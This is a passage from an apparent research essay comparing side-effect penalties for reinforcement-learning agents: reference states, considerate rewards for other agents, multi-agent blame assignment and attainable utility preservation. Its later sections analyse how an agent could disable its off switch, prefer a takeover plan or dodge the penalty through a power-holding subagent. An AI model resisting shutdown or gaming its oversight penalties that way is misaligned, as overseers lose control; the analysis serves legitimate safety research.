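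Neither group tested the full method in these environments, so we can only infer how it would behave there. We can start by adding only a reference state. In the kitchen and with the doll, nothing changes unless an agent acts, so with a do-nothing baseline the reference state is the initial state. The agent then gets no extra reward for making its future tasks easier than they were at the start.

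For the doll, this removes agent 1's gain from bringing it closer. In the example with invented distances, agent 1 starts six steps from the doll and now receives the same auxiliary reward whether it leaves the doll at its own door, in the original place or anywhere in between. Agent 6, however, must walk eight steps if the doll is at agent 1's door and only two if it is in the original place. As in Salt, the auxiliary reward makes agent 1 indifferent between these outcomes, so agent 6 is still not protected. A small weight on agent 6's return would now be enough to keep the doll in its place.

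The results in Peanut and Salt would stay the same. After one step of cleaning, the first agent can cook as well as it could at the start, so there is no loss for disinfecting to repair. It can also reach the salt equally well on both shelves, so neither shelf involves a loss. In Salad, the agent would still close the fridge, because spoiled food is a loss for it too. Only the result in Cookies would change. A hot oven is an improvement on the initial state, so the agent would no longer spend a step on it. The same is true of the losses-only version of the considerate reward.

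Also replacing the others' tasks with the original ones, in which the agent might have to bring about any possible state, makes a larger difference. Agent 1 finishes at the door where it began. If the doll is also back in its place, the final state matches the reference state, and the agent gets the highest possible future-task reward. If the doll is somewhere else, all the goal states with the doll in its original place are further away, and the agent gets no extra reward for the goals that are now closer. So the full method would probably leave the doll where it was, as the losses-only version does.

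It would also tend to return the salt to its original shelf, which would suit the shorter cook. In the run with the other-regarding term, she needed no more steps than she would have from the initial state, so the salt must have been about as easy for her to reach at the beginning.

In both cases, the agent would be protecting the existing arrangement, and the others would benefit because it happened to suit them. If the old shelf were full and the agent found a high shelf and a low one equally convenient, it could again be indifferent about which to use.

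The extra step in Peanut remains a problem even for the full method. After the first agent has cleaned for one step, goal states in which the kitchen is free of contamination are still slightly further away than at the start. The agent would prevent this small loss, like that of the open drawer, only if future tasks had a high weight. The loss would be the same size whether the next cook had a severe allergy or none. Peanut is therefore better evidence against relying on a self-regarding term than the doll experiment, which mainly shows what can happen without a reference state.

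### When the other person needs a change

Using a reference state can harm other people if they need something to change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* bases its gridworlds on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 at every step. It can smash vats next to it, and in some gridworlds this is the only way to free a trapped person.

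In the simplest of these gridworlds, the occupied vat stands on the agent's shortest path. The experimenters tested different combinations of rewards and recorded the rescue rate over the last 100 training episodes:

| Reward | Rescue rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 98.7% |
| With a side-effect penalty based on the agent's own values | 0.3% |
| With the penalty and a term for the trapped person | 99.8% |

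The agent with only the task reward freed the person by accident when it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. When the vat was off the shortest path, the same agent never rescued anyone. The penalty stopped the agent from taking the shortcut, which also prevented the rescue.

This penalty already uses a stepwise baseline, and in its reference state the vat is whole and the person is still inside. Smashing the vat therefore counts as a loss, and the rescue adds nothing to the agent's own values to offset it. With both terms, the agent smashed the vat to free the person, but in a matching gridworld with an empty vat it left the vat whole in 99.2% of cases.

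The agent estimates the trapped person's situation from its own experience. During training it sometimes walks into a vat and cannot get out until the episode ends, so it learns that being inside one is bad. It then applies these learned values to the trapped person's position. Alamdari and colleagues describe an earlier method, Empathetic Q-learning, that also estimates another agent's value by swapping the two agents' positions. They point out that the method assumes the other agent gets at least some of the same rewards.

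Swapping positions would also solve the doll problem, since agent 1 could work out how far the others have to walk from their doors. It would not be enough in Peanut, because an agent without allergies can cook in a kitchen cleaned only as often as it likes, and it will never learn from its own experience that the next cook cannot.

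## When the agents act at the same time

Students who share a kitchen with a robot will rarely wait outside until it has finished. If they cook alongside it, the result of each of its actions also depends on what they are doing. With one other agent, the acting agent's transition probabilities become

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

Here $\pi_2(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the other agent chooses action $b$ in state $s$, and $T$ gives the probability of the next state when the two agents choose $a$ and $b$. As long as $\pi_2$ is fixed, the acting agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, though perhaps a less predictable one, so Alamdari and colleagues assume fixed policies in this setting too.

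When agents act at the same time, harm can begin and end while the agent causing it is still working. Suppose an agent is carrying a tool that a colleague needs for five steps, starting at step 10. The agent has no more use for the tool after step 20, but returns it at step 90 and leaves at step 100. The colleague waits 80 steps instead of 10 but has finished by step 100 either way, so a term computed only from the final state leaves out the 70 unnecessary steps of waiting.

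### A share of the others' reward at every step

The 2021 paper by Alamdari and colleagues therefore gives the acting agent a share of the others' rewards as they occur:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

The outer sum runs over the other agents. Each has a caring coefficient $\alpha_i$ and a set of possible reward functions $r^{(i)}_j$, and $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that $r^{(i)}_j$ is the real one. If the colleague loses 1 for every step of waiting and has a coefficient of 0.5, keeping the tool for those 70 steps lowers the acting agent's return by 35. The agent will take the tool back early if the trip lowers its return by less than 35.

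The formula also covers the sequential setting if the acting agent keeps receiving these rewards until the other agents have finished. Without discounting, the rewards it receives after its own last step add up, on average, to the return that a value function would have predicted.

Under the formula, the agent also has less reason to delay finishing. In the sequential setting, a robot could avoid the penalty for a student's negative return by never finishing, so that she never starts. A student who is already cooking loses reward at every step whether or not the robot has finished, so the robot can't avoid its share of her losses by waiting.

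### Two box makers and one key

Alamdari and colleagues tested this reward in Craft-World, where both agents now start at the same time in the same corner. They still share one key and lose 1 per step. To limit the number of states, the experimenters removed the acting agent's option to carry extra materials for the other.

The second agent follows fixed rules. It takes the key if the key is available and otherwise collects the hammer and the wood. If only the key is missing, it waits at the storage place near the exit. Once it has made its box, it returns the key to the storage place and leaves. If the acting agent has left with the key, the second agent receives a reward of −100 because it cannot complete its task.

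With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and no discounting, the acting agent learned three different policies, depending on the weight $\alpha_2$:

| Weight $\alpha_2$ | What the acting agent does | Its own reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first and returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

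The two switching weights follow from the rewards. Returning the key costs the acting agent one step and saves the second agent 90 points. It is worthwhile if

$$-25 - 33\alpha_2 > -24 - 123\alpha_2, \qquad \text{that is, if } \alpha_2 > \tfrac{1}{90}$$

Giving way costs the acting agent eight more steps and saves the second agent eight:

$$-33 - 25\alpha_2 > -25 - 33\alpha_2, \qquad \text{that is, if } \alpha_2 > 1$$

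The first threshold depends on the penalty that the experimenters chose for an agent without a key. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would have been 1/990.

The second switch leaves the total at −58 and changes only who has to wait. In the sequential Craft-World, weights above 1 lowered the average because agents sometimes gave up more reward than others gained from it. Here, each step one agent waits saves the other one step. If the second agent lost 2 points for each step of delay, the acting agent would give way at any weight above 1/2, and the total would rise.

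With these figures, a final-state term can miss a delay to the second agent. Suppose the acting agent uses the key first, returns it, and stands by the exit for eight steps until the second agent has finished. Its own reward is −33, and the second agent has no further losses to come. Both are also true if the acting agent gives way at the start. A final-state term therefore scores the two policies equally at any weight, although giving way lets the second agent finish eight steps sooner. If the acting agent instead receives a share of the second agent's reward at every step, giving way scores $8\alpha_2$ higher.

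### A meal that the agent could use later

Suppose a person is about to eat food that the agent could use in a future task. The agent has no current task, so anything it does about the food is interference.

A self-regarding term without a baseline gives the agent more reward for taking the food away than for standing by. In the two-state example from Krakovna and colleagues, the rewards were 0.95 and 0.545.

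Neither group tested an other-regarding term on such a meal. Under the formula for simultaneous agents, the agent would receive a share of the person's reward for eating and lose that share if it took the food. An agent with both terms would therefore leave her the food if her weighted and discounted reward exceeded 0.95 − 0.545 = 0.405.

This requires the agent to know what the meal is worth to her. Suppose she would enjoy it and receive a reward of 1, but the agent believes there is a 0.7 probability that it will make her ill, for a reward of −1. The agent then calculates an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and takes away a meal she would have enjoyed.

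The reward also has to arrive when she eats. A final-state term includes only the return she can still expect, so a meal she has already eaten adds nothing. If the agent holds the food back until its own task is done, the meal still counts. A considerate agent with a final-state term would therefore have a reason to delay her lunch, even if it knew her wishes perfectly. The losses-only version has the same fault, because it compares her prospects with those in the initial state, when she had not yet eaten.

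A do-nothing baseline also stops the self-regarding agent from taking the food, but only because the loss of the food no longer counts as the agent's doing. The person's interest in eating plays no part in this, and the calculation would be the same if a rat were eating the food. The following table extends the comparison to two further cases, again by inference, and assumes that the agent knows the person's rewards:

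| What is about to happen | Self-regarding, no baseline | Self-regarding, with baseline | Share of the person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person eats her lunch | Agent takes the food | Agent leaves it | Agent leaves it |
| A rat eats her lunch | Agent takes the food | Agent leaves it | Agent saves it for her |
| A person eats spoiled food | Agent takes the food | Agent leaves it | Agent takes the food |

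The agent without a baseline also rescues the lunch from the rat, but only to keep it for its own future tasks.

### A visitor who might break the vase

The proof that a baseline removes the incentive to interfere applies only to deterministic environments. To illustrate the difficulty that randomness creates, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent standing still in a room when a visitor comes in. The visitor knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

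We can work out what their original formula would do here. Consider a future task that needs the vase, and ignore the number of steps it takes. Both the agent and the hypothetical reference agent must be able to complete it, and the formula treats these outcomes as independent, as if each agent had a visitor of its own:

- If the agent stands by, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
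- If the agent keeps the visitor out, its own vase is safe and the reference agent's survives with probability 0.9, so the result is 0.9.

The agent therefore has a reason to keep the visitor out despite the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's world with one where chance events turn out the same way. In a simulation, this means using the same random seed, the number from which the program generates all its chance events. The visitor then breaks the vase in both worlds or in neither. Standing by and keeping the visitor out are now worth 0.9 each, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

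They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. A robot in a real room sees only one course of events, so it cannot find out what the same visitor would have done if the robot had stayed still. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, also notes that in a stochastic environment the state after inaction is generally a random variable, so there is no single reference state to compare with.

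Giving the agent a share of other people's rewards requires no reference state, but it can lead the agent to interfere deliberately. Suppose the owner of the vase loses 20 if it breaks, the visitor loses 1 if the agent keeps her out, and both people have a coefficient of 1. The average loss is then 2 if the agent lets her in and 1 if it keeps her out, so it keeps her out. If the visit were worth 3 to her, the agent would let her in and accept the risk to the vase.

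### People who react to the agent

Even a perfect copy of the random events is not enough to calculate the do-nothing baseline if people behave differently because of the agent. For example, a resident may cook dinner only when the robot is idle. The designer then has to predict which ingredients she would have used, even though she rarely cooks while the robot is in service.

In their gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the baseline from what had happened when the agent stayed put. If it had never stayed put in a given state, they assumed that state would not change. This estimate gave similar results to an exact baseline. In a busy kitchen, the assumption that nothing changes would often be wrong, because people keep cooking while the robot stands still.

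People's reactions also make it harder to say which effects are the agent's own. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) shows how to divide an action's effect into a part that passes through other agents' responses and a part that passes through the environment. In one gridworld experiment, a planner tells other agents which objects to pick up. The experimenters changed one instruction from a pink object to a green one. The total effect was the same as if they had changed the instructed agent's action directly, and all of it passed through that agent's response, because the planner cannot move anything itself.

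A do-nothing baseline does not divide effects in this way. Suppose a robot announces that dinner is ready and a student knocks over a vase as she hurries to the table. The vase would have stayed whole without the announcement, so the robot receives the full penalty. A decomposition could show that the effect passed through the student's response, but the designer would still have to decide how much to penalize the robot for it.

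Small actions can also have large consequences when many people react to one another. If the robot steps aside, a different student may reach the stove first, and the rest of the evening may change. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem for chaotic environments in general. The agent's world differs so much from the baseline world that almost every action brings a large penalty. A high weight on the penalty makes the agent do nothing, but with a low weight it may cause damage, because the penalty does not distinguish damage from harmless changes. Using the same random seed for both worlds would not help much, since they soon contain different events.

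### When several agents learn

If the other agents also learn, $\pi_2$ is no longer fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that when one agent changes its policy, the transitions and rewards that the others experience change as well. So what the acting agent has learned about the effects of its actions may become wrong.

The simultaneous Craft-World experiment avoids this difficulty because the second agent always takes the key when it can and always returns it. If both agents instead learned with the considerate reward and the same weight on each other, we can infer from the experiment's rewards that both would prefer to take the key first at any weight below 1 and second at any weight above 1. With a weight above 1, they might wait for each other beside the key, losing a point at every step. If the second agent learned from its task reward alone, it could save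 a step by not returning the key, and an acting agent that had let it go first would be stuck.

Some harm also arises only when several agents act together. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the example of a narrow warehouse corridor. One robot carrying a large shelf causes little trouble there, but several at once block human workers. In their method, each robot first plans for its own task. A central program then calculates the joint penalty, divides it among the robots and has them plan again, with their tasks still taking priority.

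The division depends on how far each robot could have lowered the penalty by itself, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf. If $R(s)$ is the joint penalty in state $s$, $R^*$ the highest possible penalty, and $m_i$ the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved, its share is

$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_k b_k}\, R(s), \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^* + R(s) - m_i\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With invented numbers, let $R(s) = 4$ and $R^* = 6$. One robot could have lowered the penalty to 1 and another could not have lowered it at all. Then $b_i$ is 4.5 for the robot that had an alternative and 3 for the one that had none, and their shares are 2.4 and 1.6. The formula thus assigns 40% of the penalty to a robot that could have done nothing about it.

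In a test with two real robots, whose routes made some side effects unavoidable, this method reduced the rate at which they entered harmful states from 40.33% to 10.33%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also adapted the considerate reward to this setting, but the rate was then 46.83%, higher than with no protection. They explain that each robot was less cautious because it bore less of the joint penalty. This result is weak evidence against the original formula by Alamdari and colleagues, because the adaptation uses the part of the penalty attributed to others instead of the others' own rewards, and because the standard deviations were about five percentage points.

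The robots in this method plan again but do not learn together. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that the penalties apply to the robots' original plans and may not prevent side effects once the plans change. They reduce this problem by training a model to predict penalties in new situations.

The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* listed multi-agent settings as an open question in 2020, when research on side effects with several learners was already scarce. Little of the work from 2025 and 2026 appears to address this question. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, for example, uses only one learning agent and a person in a vat who never moves.

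*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* comes closer, since an assistant, its user and a bystander all act at once. The experimenters add up the bystander's empowerment over the whole episode and compare the total with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They use the whole episode because a new goal appears whenever the user or the bystander reaches one, so there is no natural end at which to measure the damage. Temporary obstruction therefore counts even if the assistant clears the way before the episode ends. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated gridworlds. The assistant was again the only agent that learned, and the experimenters leave to future work the case of bystanders who adapt to repeated obstruction.

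## Protecting others by limiting the agent's own power

An agent can harm others through what it gains as well as through what it destroys. In the doll experiment, agent 1 made its next visit easier by bringing the doll to its own door. A self-regarding term that counts only losses would not penalize this. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains too. Alexander Turner, who developed it, argued that limiting an agent's gains could protect other people even if the agent knew nothing about them.

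### Charging for gains as well as losses

AUP compares each action with a single step of doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could achieve by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible. The agent does not pursue these auxiliary goals. It only estimates how well it could. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, defined its reward as

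$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The numerator adds up the sizes of the changes in the agent's abilities, counting both gains and losses. The denominator is the total value the agent would have after doing nothing, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten does not change the penalty. By contrast, the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues penalizes only losses when it uses a baseline.

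An example with invented numbers shows what this changes. A robot and Chloe share the only key to a storeroom, and the one auxiliary goal is to fetch something from there. If the robot leaves the key on its hook, Chloe will soon arrive and the two will take turns with it, so each has a value of 0.5. This is the robot's only chance to take the key for itself. If it does, its value rises to 0.9 and Chloe's falls to 0. With a weight of 1 and no scaling:

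- A self-regarding term that counts only losses charges nothing, because the robot has lost nothing.
- AUP charges 0.4, the size of the robot's gain.
- An other-regarding term charges 0.5, the size of Chloe's loss.

If keeping the key were worth 0.3 to the robot in its current task, the robot would take the key under the first term but not under the other two. A future-task reward without a baseline would give the robot 0.4 for taking it.

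AUP and the other-regarding term agree here because the robot gains what Chloe loses. The next table adds three actions where the robot's gain does not match Chloe's loss. In that table, the other-regarding term counts only losses.

| What the robot does | Robot's value | Chloe's value | Self-regarding, losses only | AUP | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
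| Has a second key cut | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Drops the key down a drain | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocks a ramp that only Chloe needs | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

AUP discourages the robot from having a second key cut, even though the key would help both of them, and gives it no reason to keep the ramp clear.

Another reason Turner and colleagues counted gains is that people need to be able to correct the agent. Staying on is a gain compared with being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone lets the agent disable its off switch, as happened in the 2018 experiment with relative reachability.

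They tested this in five gridworlds. The agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling its off switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt (Offset) and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions. A pass means the best possible outcome:

| Penalty | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
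|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, baseline started only once | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The result in Correction depended on counting gains, and the result in Offset depended on restarting the baseline at every step. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with both choices, so the table is evidence for those choices rather than for random auxiliary goals.

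Krakovna was not sure that penalizing gains in the agent's power was a good idea. In the discussion below Turner's 2018 post introducing AUP, she pointed out that the off switch could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. A penalty on every gain applies in both cases. She worried that it could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires.

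### Turner's argument from power

In the blog series *Reframing Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) gave a general reason to expect an agent's gains to come with losses for other people.

Turner starts from the idea that an event matters to someone because it changes their ability to get what they want, which he calls their attainable utility. The same event can affect different agents in opposite ways. In his example, if the ocean covers a forest, the deer become less able to survive there and the fish become more able.

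Agents also change one another's attainable utility. Turner imagines capturing somebody else's settlement, fortifying it and hiring guards to keep the owner out. He now has many options, including giving the land back, while the owner has almost none. "Just because I can get you what you want, doesn't mean I will", he writes. A penalty term that counts only the agent's own losses does not count the owner's loss, because the conqueror can still do everything the owner wanted to do with the land.

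To explain why an agent would do this, he proposes what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, that the best policies for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes "because of power-seeking incentives". A goal is unaligned if the best policies for it are not what people want. A catastrophe for somebody is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want, and power is the ability to achieve many different goals.

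Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and an agent that controls a resource can keep others from using it. Turner illustrates this with two agents, Ogre and Giant, that have identical reward functions. Each is rewarded for its own power, so they still compete, just as two agents rewarded for drinking coffee would compete for the coffee.

He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future. The second is that, unless an agent's goal is to harm people, it realistically has an incentive to take control from them only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal.

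If agents cause catastrophes because they seek power, removing the incentive to gain power should remove the incentive to cause a catastrophe. Turner therefore proposes an agent that receives the reward for its task minus a penalty for changing its own power. He calls this AUP-conceptual, to distinguish it from any particular formula. Such an agent running a paperclip business would make modest improvements to production rather than build many factories or copy itself. It would preserve people's prospects "without even knowing who we are or what we want". Since it would not have gained power over people, they could still switch it off if they disliked what it was doing.

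Turner acknowledges that the penalty holds back well-meaning agents just as much. An agent meant to protect humanity from dangerous AI systems, for example, would need a great deal of power.

### Whether harm and power go together

Turner's account of impact fits the storeroom key better than it fits Alice's garden, where she may mind the trampling even if her flowers recover. Turner acknowledges that a goal can depend on past events, and gives the example of an agent that values only worlds in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. He thinks human goals are rarely so fragile, because people who still have energy, resources and time can build something good again. His argument is plausible for catastrophes but leaves out some ordinary harms in a kitchen or a garden.

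When Turner finished the series, he put the probability that the conjecture is true at 70%, and the probability that AUP-conceptual would prevent catastrophe if the conjecture is true at 85%. Multiplying these gives about a 60% chance that the whole argument works. He had also proved theorems about when agents seek power, but they cover only optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe, which he called unrealistic for real agents.

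*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions what such theorems can show. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals. Agents unsurprisingly seek this kind of power, but we can't assume that achieving their goals will disempower humanity. For example, both the robot and Chloe gain from the second key.

This objection weakens AUP less than it weakens predictions of catastrophe. If gains in power are often harmless, AUP will prevent useful actions, but that doesn't make it unsafe. Its safety depends on whether seriously harming people also changes the agent's own abilities.

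The words "tend to" and "because of" in the conjecture cause a further difficulty. In *Human values are complicated and fragile*, a discussion of the conjecture, one reader compares it to the claim that people teleported to the moon would tend to die because of a lack of oxygen. That claim does not imply that they would live if they had oxygen. Likewise, a penalty on power changes which policy is best for the agent, and the new best policy might be harmful for another reason.

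We can state what AUP needs more exactly. Suppose that other people's loss is never more than $m$ times the change in the agent's abilities, and that the agent could complete its task without any such change by giving up $d$ of its task reward. Ignoring the scaling, it will choose a harmful way only if $\lambda$ times the change is at most $d$. The others' loss is then at most

$$\frac{m\,d}{\lambda}$$

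When the robot takes the key, Chloe loses 0.5 and the robot's ability changes by 0.4, so $m$ is 1.25. With $d = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, others would lose at most 0.125. When the robot blocks the ramp, its own ability does not change, so no value of $m$ is large enough and no weight protects Chloe.

Peanut involves the same kind of careless harm. The remaining traces do not affect the robot's own cooking, so AUP would give it no more reason to disinfect than the Krakovna-style reward did. Turner notes that such harm could also happen on a larger scale, as when an AI system triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging the power grid, without having sought power. This is consistent with his claim that the incentive to cause a catastrophe usually comes from power-seeking, because accidents can happen without any incentive. He also leaves out harm that arises only because many people deploy similar agents.

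AUP should do better when the agent has something to gain. If we compute agent 1's abilities from its own door, as in the doll experiment, bringing the doll there improves them, so AUP would penalize doing so. Similarly, if the agent takes the food from the person about to eat her lunch, it can do future tasks better than if it had done nothing, and AUP penalizes the difference. The penalty is just as large if the agent saves the lunch from a rat.

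### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

Like Krakovna, Turner suggests starting with a high weight and reducing it. He says this avoids catastrophe if a catastrophic policy requires, for example, ten times as much additional power as a reasonable one.

The reward for the catastrophic policy matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasonable plan earns 10 and raises the agent's power by 1, while a takeover earns 50 and raises it by 10. The agent prefers the reasonable plan to doing nothing once $\lambda$ is below 10, and the takeover to doing nothing once $\lambda$ is below 5. A designer who lowers $\lambda$ in small steps will therefore see the reasonable plan first.

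But if the takeover earns 200, it beats doing nothing at any weight below 20. At a weight of 15, the reasonable plan scores −5 and the takeover scores 50, so the first thing the designer sees the agent do is take over. The method works only if the reasonable plan earns more reward per unit of power than the takeover. This is easier to ensure for a task with a limited reward, such as making ten paperclips, than for one that rewards every paperclip without limit.

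### Power that the agent could have taken anyway

$Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ assumes that the agent does nothing for only one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal, so it includes everything the agent could still do afterwards. Suppose nobody else is coming for the storeroom key and the robot can take it at any time. With a discount factor of 0.996, taking it now is worth 0.9, and waiting one step before taking it is worth about 0.896. The penalty is therefore about 0.004 instead of 0.4.

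The simplest version of AUP failed the off-switch test for this reason. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on. Someone will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have lost it 250 in reward.

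The remedy was to look several steps further ahead. The agent predicts what will happen if it takes the action and then does nothing, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. If it does nothing throughout, somebody switches it off, so the two predictions differ greatly and the penalty is large. The version of AUP that passed all five tests looked ahead in this way, up to the ninth step, using a perfect model of the gridworld.

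This helps only if the opportunity disappears within the period the agent considers. A reader of the 2018 post imagined an agent that discovers it can seize control in 100 steps, and that would do so first when pursuing any auxiliary goal. Every auxiliary value then already includes the takeover, so each step towards it only brings the benefit one step closer. If the auxiliary goals earn nothing before the takeover, each step raises their values by about 0.4% when $\gamma = 0.996$. At the weight of 0.67 used in the gridworlds, the penalties for all 100 steps add up to about 0.27, less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal there.

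A low charge for reversible actions is partly intended. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if an agent is certain to be able to get from one state to another in $k$ steps and back again in $k$ steps, no auxiliary value can differ between them by more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most a share $1-\gamma^k$ of it. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and $k = 1$, this is 3%. An agent that picks up a tool and could put it back in one step therefore pays almost nothing, even if a colleague has to wait for the tool all afternoon.

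### Choosing the auxiliary goals

In the 2019 experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the box. If goals were largely unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before one happened to penalise it. Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

The 2020 paper tested this in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns, so the side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from those that would have been there without the agent.

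Turner and colleagues used only one auxiliary goal. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it observed into a single number. That number served as the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen it to have anything to do with green cells. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty |
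|---|---|---|
| Creating grey cells, easy version | higher | 27.8% |
| Removing red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Creating grey cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Creating grey cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

In the last row, the cells that appear at random are yellow. In the three tasks without them, a plain penalty for any difference from the initial state also prevented side effects well, and it did better than AUP in the second and third rows. However, it reduced the agent's reward in these tasks. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

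The results showed that AUP could work in environments with billions of states, but Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and performance varied with the choice of levels. To their surprise, the agents did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

The experiment also did not test whether AUP protects other agents. Turner and colleagues say that they "neither assume nor model" another agent, and disturbing a green cell does not give any agent power over another. AUP reduced the damage because the auxiliary goal partly depended on the same things as the green patterns. This coverage also determines how well the future-task method works, and it is separate from the argument about power.

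Turner later considered dropping the random auxiliary goals for very capable agents and instead penalising the agent for increasing "its own AU", meaning its ability to earn its primary reward. He gave a 65% probability that this is better in the superhuman case. Neither version refers to other agents, because the auxiliary goals in the earlier version are also goals for the agent itself.

This version follows the argument about power more directly, but it covers fewer side effects. A paperclip robot that breaks a vase incurs no penalty, because the breakage doesn't change its ability to make paperclips. It does incur a penalty for ordinary preparation, such as buying wire, if this makes it better able to produce paperclips later.

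A set of auxiliary goals can also be too narrow. One reader of the 2018 post imagined a set in which every goal except the agent's own depends only on how humans behave. The agent could then unleash another machine that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave the same way, which would make no difference to the goals based on behavior.

### Power held by a helper

Stuart Armstrong raised a general problem with penalties on an agent's own abilities. The agent could build a subagent, a second machine that acts on its behalf, and let the subagent acquire the power instead.

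The agent can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that helps with its primary goal but restricts its ability to pursue any other. A fully obedient subagent would trigger the penalty, because the agent could use it for any auxiliary goal and so would become more capable itself. Suppose the robot builds a helper that takes the storeroom key and brings the robot whatever it needs for its current task. If the robot wanted something from the storeroom for any other purpose, the helper would let it in exactly half the time, as if it were still taking turns with Chloe. The robot's auxiliary value remains 0.5, so AUP applies no penalty, even though Chloe can't get in at all.

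A baseline that restarts at every step makes the penalty easier to avoid. Once the helper has been built, it exists whether the robot acts or does nothing, so the penalty no longer counts the power the helper already has. A baseline that starts only once keeps comparing the robot with one that never built a helper. This makes the penalty harder to avoid but brings back the offsetting problem with the vase on the conveyor belt.

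Turner's distinction between the concept and its formulas offers a partial reply. A robot whose helper controls the storeroom has gained power in the ordinary sense, so the example reveals a problem with one way of measuring power, not with the idea of limiting it. But an agent optimises the formula it is given. Another participant in the 2018 discussion argued more generally that if AUP's formula does not capture the underlying concept, it is reasonable to worry about failures even before anyone has found one.

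An other-regarding term that includes Chloe does not have this particular weakness. She loses 0.5 whether the robot or its helper takes the key, so the robot is penalized either way.

### Later assessments

By the end of the series, Turner gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists, and he wrote that he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He was more hopeful about less capable agents, giving a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for an extremely wide class of real tasks.

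He later added a warning to the post on the conjecture. He now thinks it is a mistake to assume that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, because rewards in training mainly determine how strongly each experience changes the agent. The argument about power is about policies that are optimal for a reward function, so it may not apply to an agent that was only trained with one.

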